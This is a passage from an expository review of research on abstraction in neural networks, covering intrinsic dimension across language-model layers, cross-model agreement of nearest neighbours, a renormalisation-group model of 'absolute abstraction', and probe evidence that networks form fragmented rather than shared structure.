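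Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true dimension cannot increase from layer to layer, but their proof applies to a layer's whole input. Cheng and colleagues measured only the last token's position, which at first holds information about one token and none about the other 19. Attention then copies information into that position from the rest of the passage, so its dimension can really increase even though the dimension of the whole passage can't. The rise they found therefore conflicts less with the proof than a rise in an image network does. The estimator may still exaggerate the rise if the variance also spreads more evenly over the available directions.

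The result fits the other idea in Bengio and colleagues' work, that a good representation disentangles factors and keeps them, but it rules out a simple view of abstraction as compression. A layer that encodes tense, topic and sentiment separately should have more dimensions than one that encodes only the last word. Dimension falls in later layers, and the top token under the logit lens also settles late, which suggests that language models first assemble many properties of a text and then narrow the options for the next token. On this reading, disentangling describes the earlier layers and compression describes the later ones.

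The evidence for this order is still indirect. Ordinary probes show that a property can be read from the representations, but they don't show that its direction is the same in every context. Cheng and colleagues leave establishing a causal link between dimension and language processing to future work. They also report that models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the average prediction error. That correlation is based on 15 points from only five models.

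Cheng and colleagues suggest that method may partly explain why their result differs from that of an earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues, in which semantic information appeared while the dimension was *falling*. The earlier study averaged over all the tokens instead of taking the last one, and looked for meaning with nearest neighbours instead of a trained classifier. As with the late class clusters in image networks, the depth at which information seems to appear depends on how researchers look for it.

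### Do different networks arrive at the same structure?

If general properties are real features of the world, different networks might find the same ones. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is a strong version of this idea. Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Absolute abstraction* as the claim that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different kinds of input such as images and text, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They say empirical support for the hypothesis is growing.

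Cheng and colleagues provide a limited test. For each passage, they found its nearest neighbour in one model and checked how that neighbour ranked in another model. With N passages, their measure is

Δ = (2/N) × average rank

Δ is close to 0 if the nearest neighbour in the first model is also the nearest in the second, and close to 1 if the first model's neighbours don't help predict the second's. With 10,000 passages, Δ is 0.1 if the first model's nearest neighbours have an average rank of 500 in the second. Δ was consistently low where the high-dimensional peaks of two models overlapped, so passages largely had the same neighbours in both models. The neighbours in Pythia and OPT, the models with the highest dimensions, predicted those in the other models better than the reverse. This suggests that Pythia and OPT kept distinctions that the others had lost.

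All five models are transformers of about the same size, trained to predict the next token, probably on similar collections of text. Similar training could explain their agreement, so the result provides little evidence about convergence between image and text models or between models with very different objectives. Agreement about neighbours also doesn't show that the models form abstractions, since two patchwork networks trained on the same photographs might group them the same way because both had learned the same separate rules.

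Orientale Caputo and colleagues take a more theoretical route. In a preprint revised in March 2026, they argue that depth is not enough for abstraction and that the training data must also be broad. They borrow a method from physics, the *renormalisation group*, which repeatedly removes fine detail from a description and then restores its original size. In their version, a representation is a list of yes-or-no features, ordered from the broadest to the most detailed, and each step imitates what happens when the data cover a wider range of things:

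1. Add a new, very broad feature that is present half of the time and is independent of all the others.
2. Make the state with no features more common, by just enough to keep the overall entropy the same at the end of the step.
3. Drop the most detailed feature.

For a given entropy, repeating these steps leads to the same final distribution from any starting point. This distribution is closely related to the *Hierarchical Feature Model*, in which the probability of a state depends only on its most detailed active feature. If that feature is number m, counting from the broadest, the probability is proportional to exp(−gm), where g is a constant. With three features and exp(−g) = 0.4, the state with no active features has a probability of 51%, and the state with only the broadest feature has 20%. Each of the two states whose most detailed feature is the second has 8%, and each of the four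 that include the third has 3%.

The researchers call this end state "absolutely abstract" because it doesn't depend on what the data are about. They tested the idea on deep belief networks like those Xie and Marsili had studied and on autoencoders, which compress images and then reconstruct them. They broadened the training data from images of the digit 2 to all digits, then to letters and clothing. In general, the distribution of states in a layer moved closer to the predicted one with broader data and deeper layers. In the deep belief networks, however, the distribution at a fixed depth first approached the prediction and then moved away as the data continued to broaden. The researchers take this as a sign that broader data require deeper networks.

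There are two reasons for caution about the match. The researchers compared each network with the model using the feature order and value of g that fitted best, which gave them a good deal of freedom. In the autoencoders, g also approached the value at which the predicted distribution becomes uniform, so part of the improvement could just reflect the states becoming equally common. However, they point out that the ten most frequent states in the deepest autoencoder trained on the broadest data were the ten that the model predicts.

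A larger problem here is that this definition of abstraction ignores meaning and depends only on how often each state occurs. If we took a network whose states had the predicted frequencies and randomly reassigned images to states without changing those frequencies, it would count as equally abstract, even though one state might now contain an unrelated shoe, letter and digit. *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) had already warned that the analogy between deep networks and the renormalisation group holds for any hierarchical Bayesian model and is not enough to explain how networks learn. Orientale Caputo and colleagues improve the analogy by adding breadth, but their measure still cannot distinguish a network whose states group related images from one whose states group images at random.

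A more direct test does support their emphasis on breadth. Li and Webb's small networks generally relied more on an abstract role after more varied training. A patchwork needs a new rule for every new kind of case, so it becomes less efficient as the cases multiply.

### Correct answers without a common structure

Freeborn describes understanding in deep networks as fractured, made up of fragments that each work locally, and most of these measurements are compatible with that description. In Zeng and Wang's sessions without inference, the models beat chance before each switch, and a probe could read the context from their activations 79% of the time, averaged over pairs of words and all layers. But the context directions for different words had a parallelism score of only 0.41, and the models did not reliably carry a correction over from one word to the next. Anyone who tested the models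 only between switches would have seen good answers and readable context, but not this failure to carry corrections over.

Even in the successful sessions, the same score was only 0.50. The researchers estimated each direction from a limited number of trials, and the resulting noise lowers the score, so the true directions may be closer to parallel. Taken at face value, 0.50 is midway between the grid and the one-hot layout, meaning that the encoding of context was partly common to all the words and partly specific to each one.
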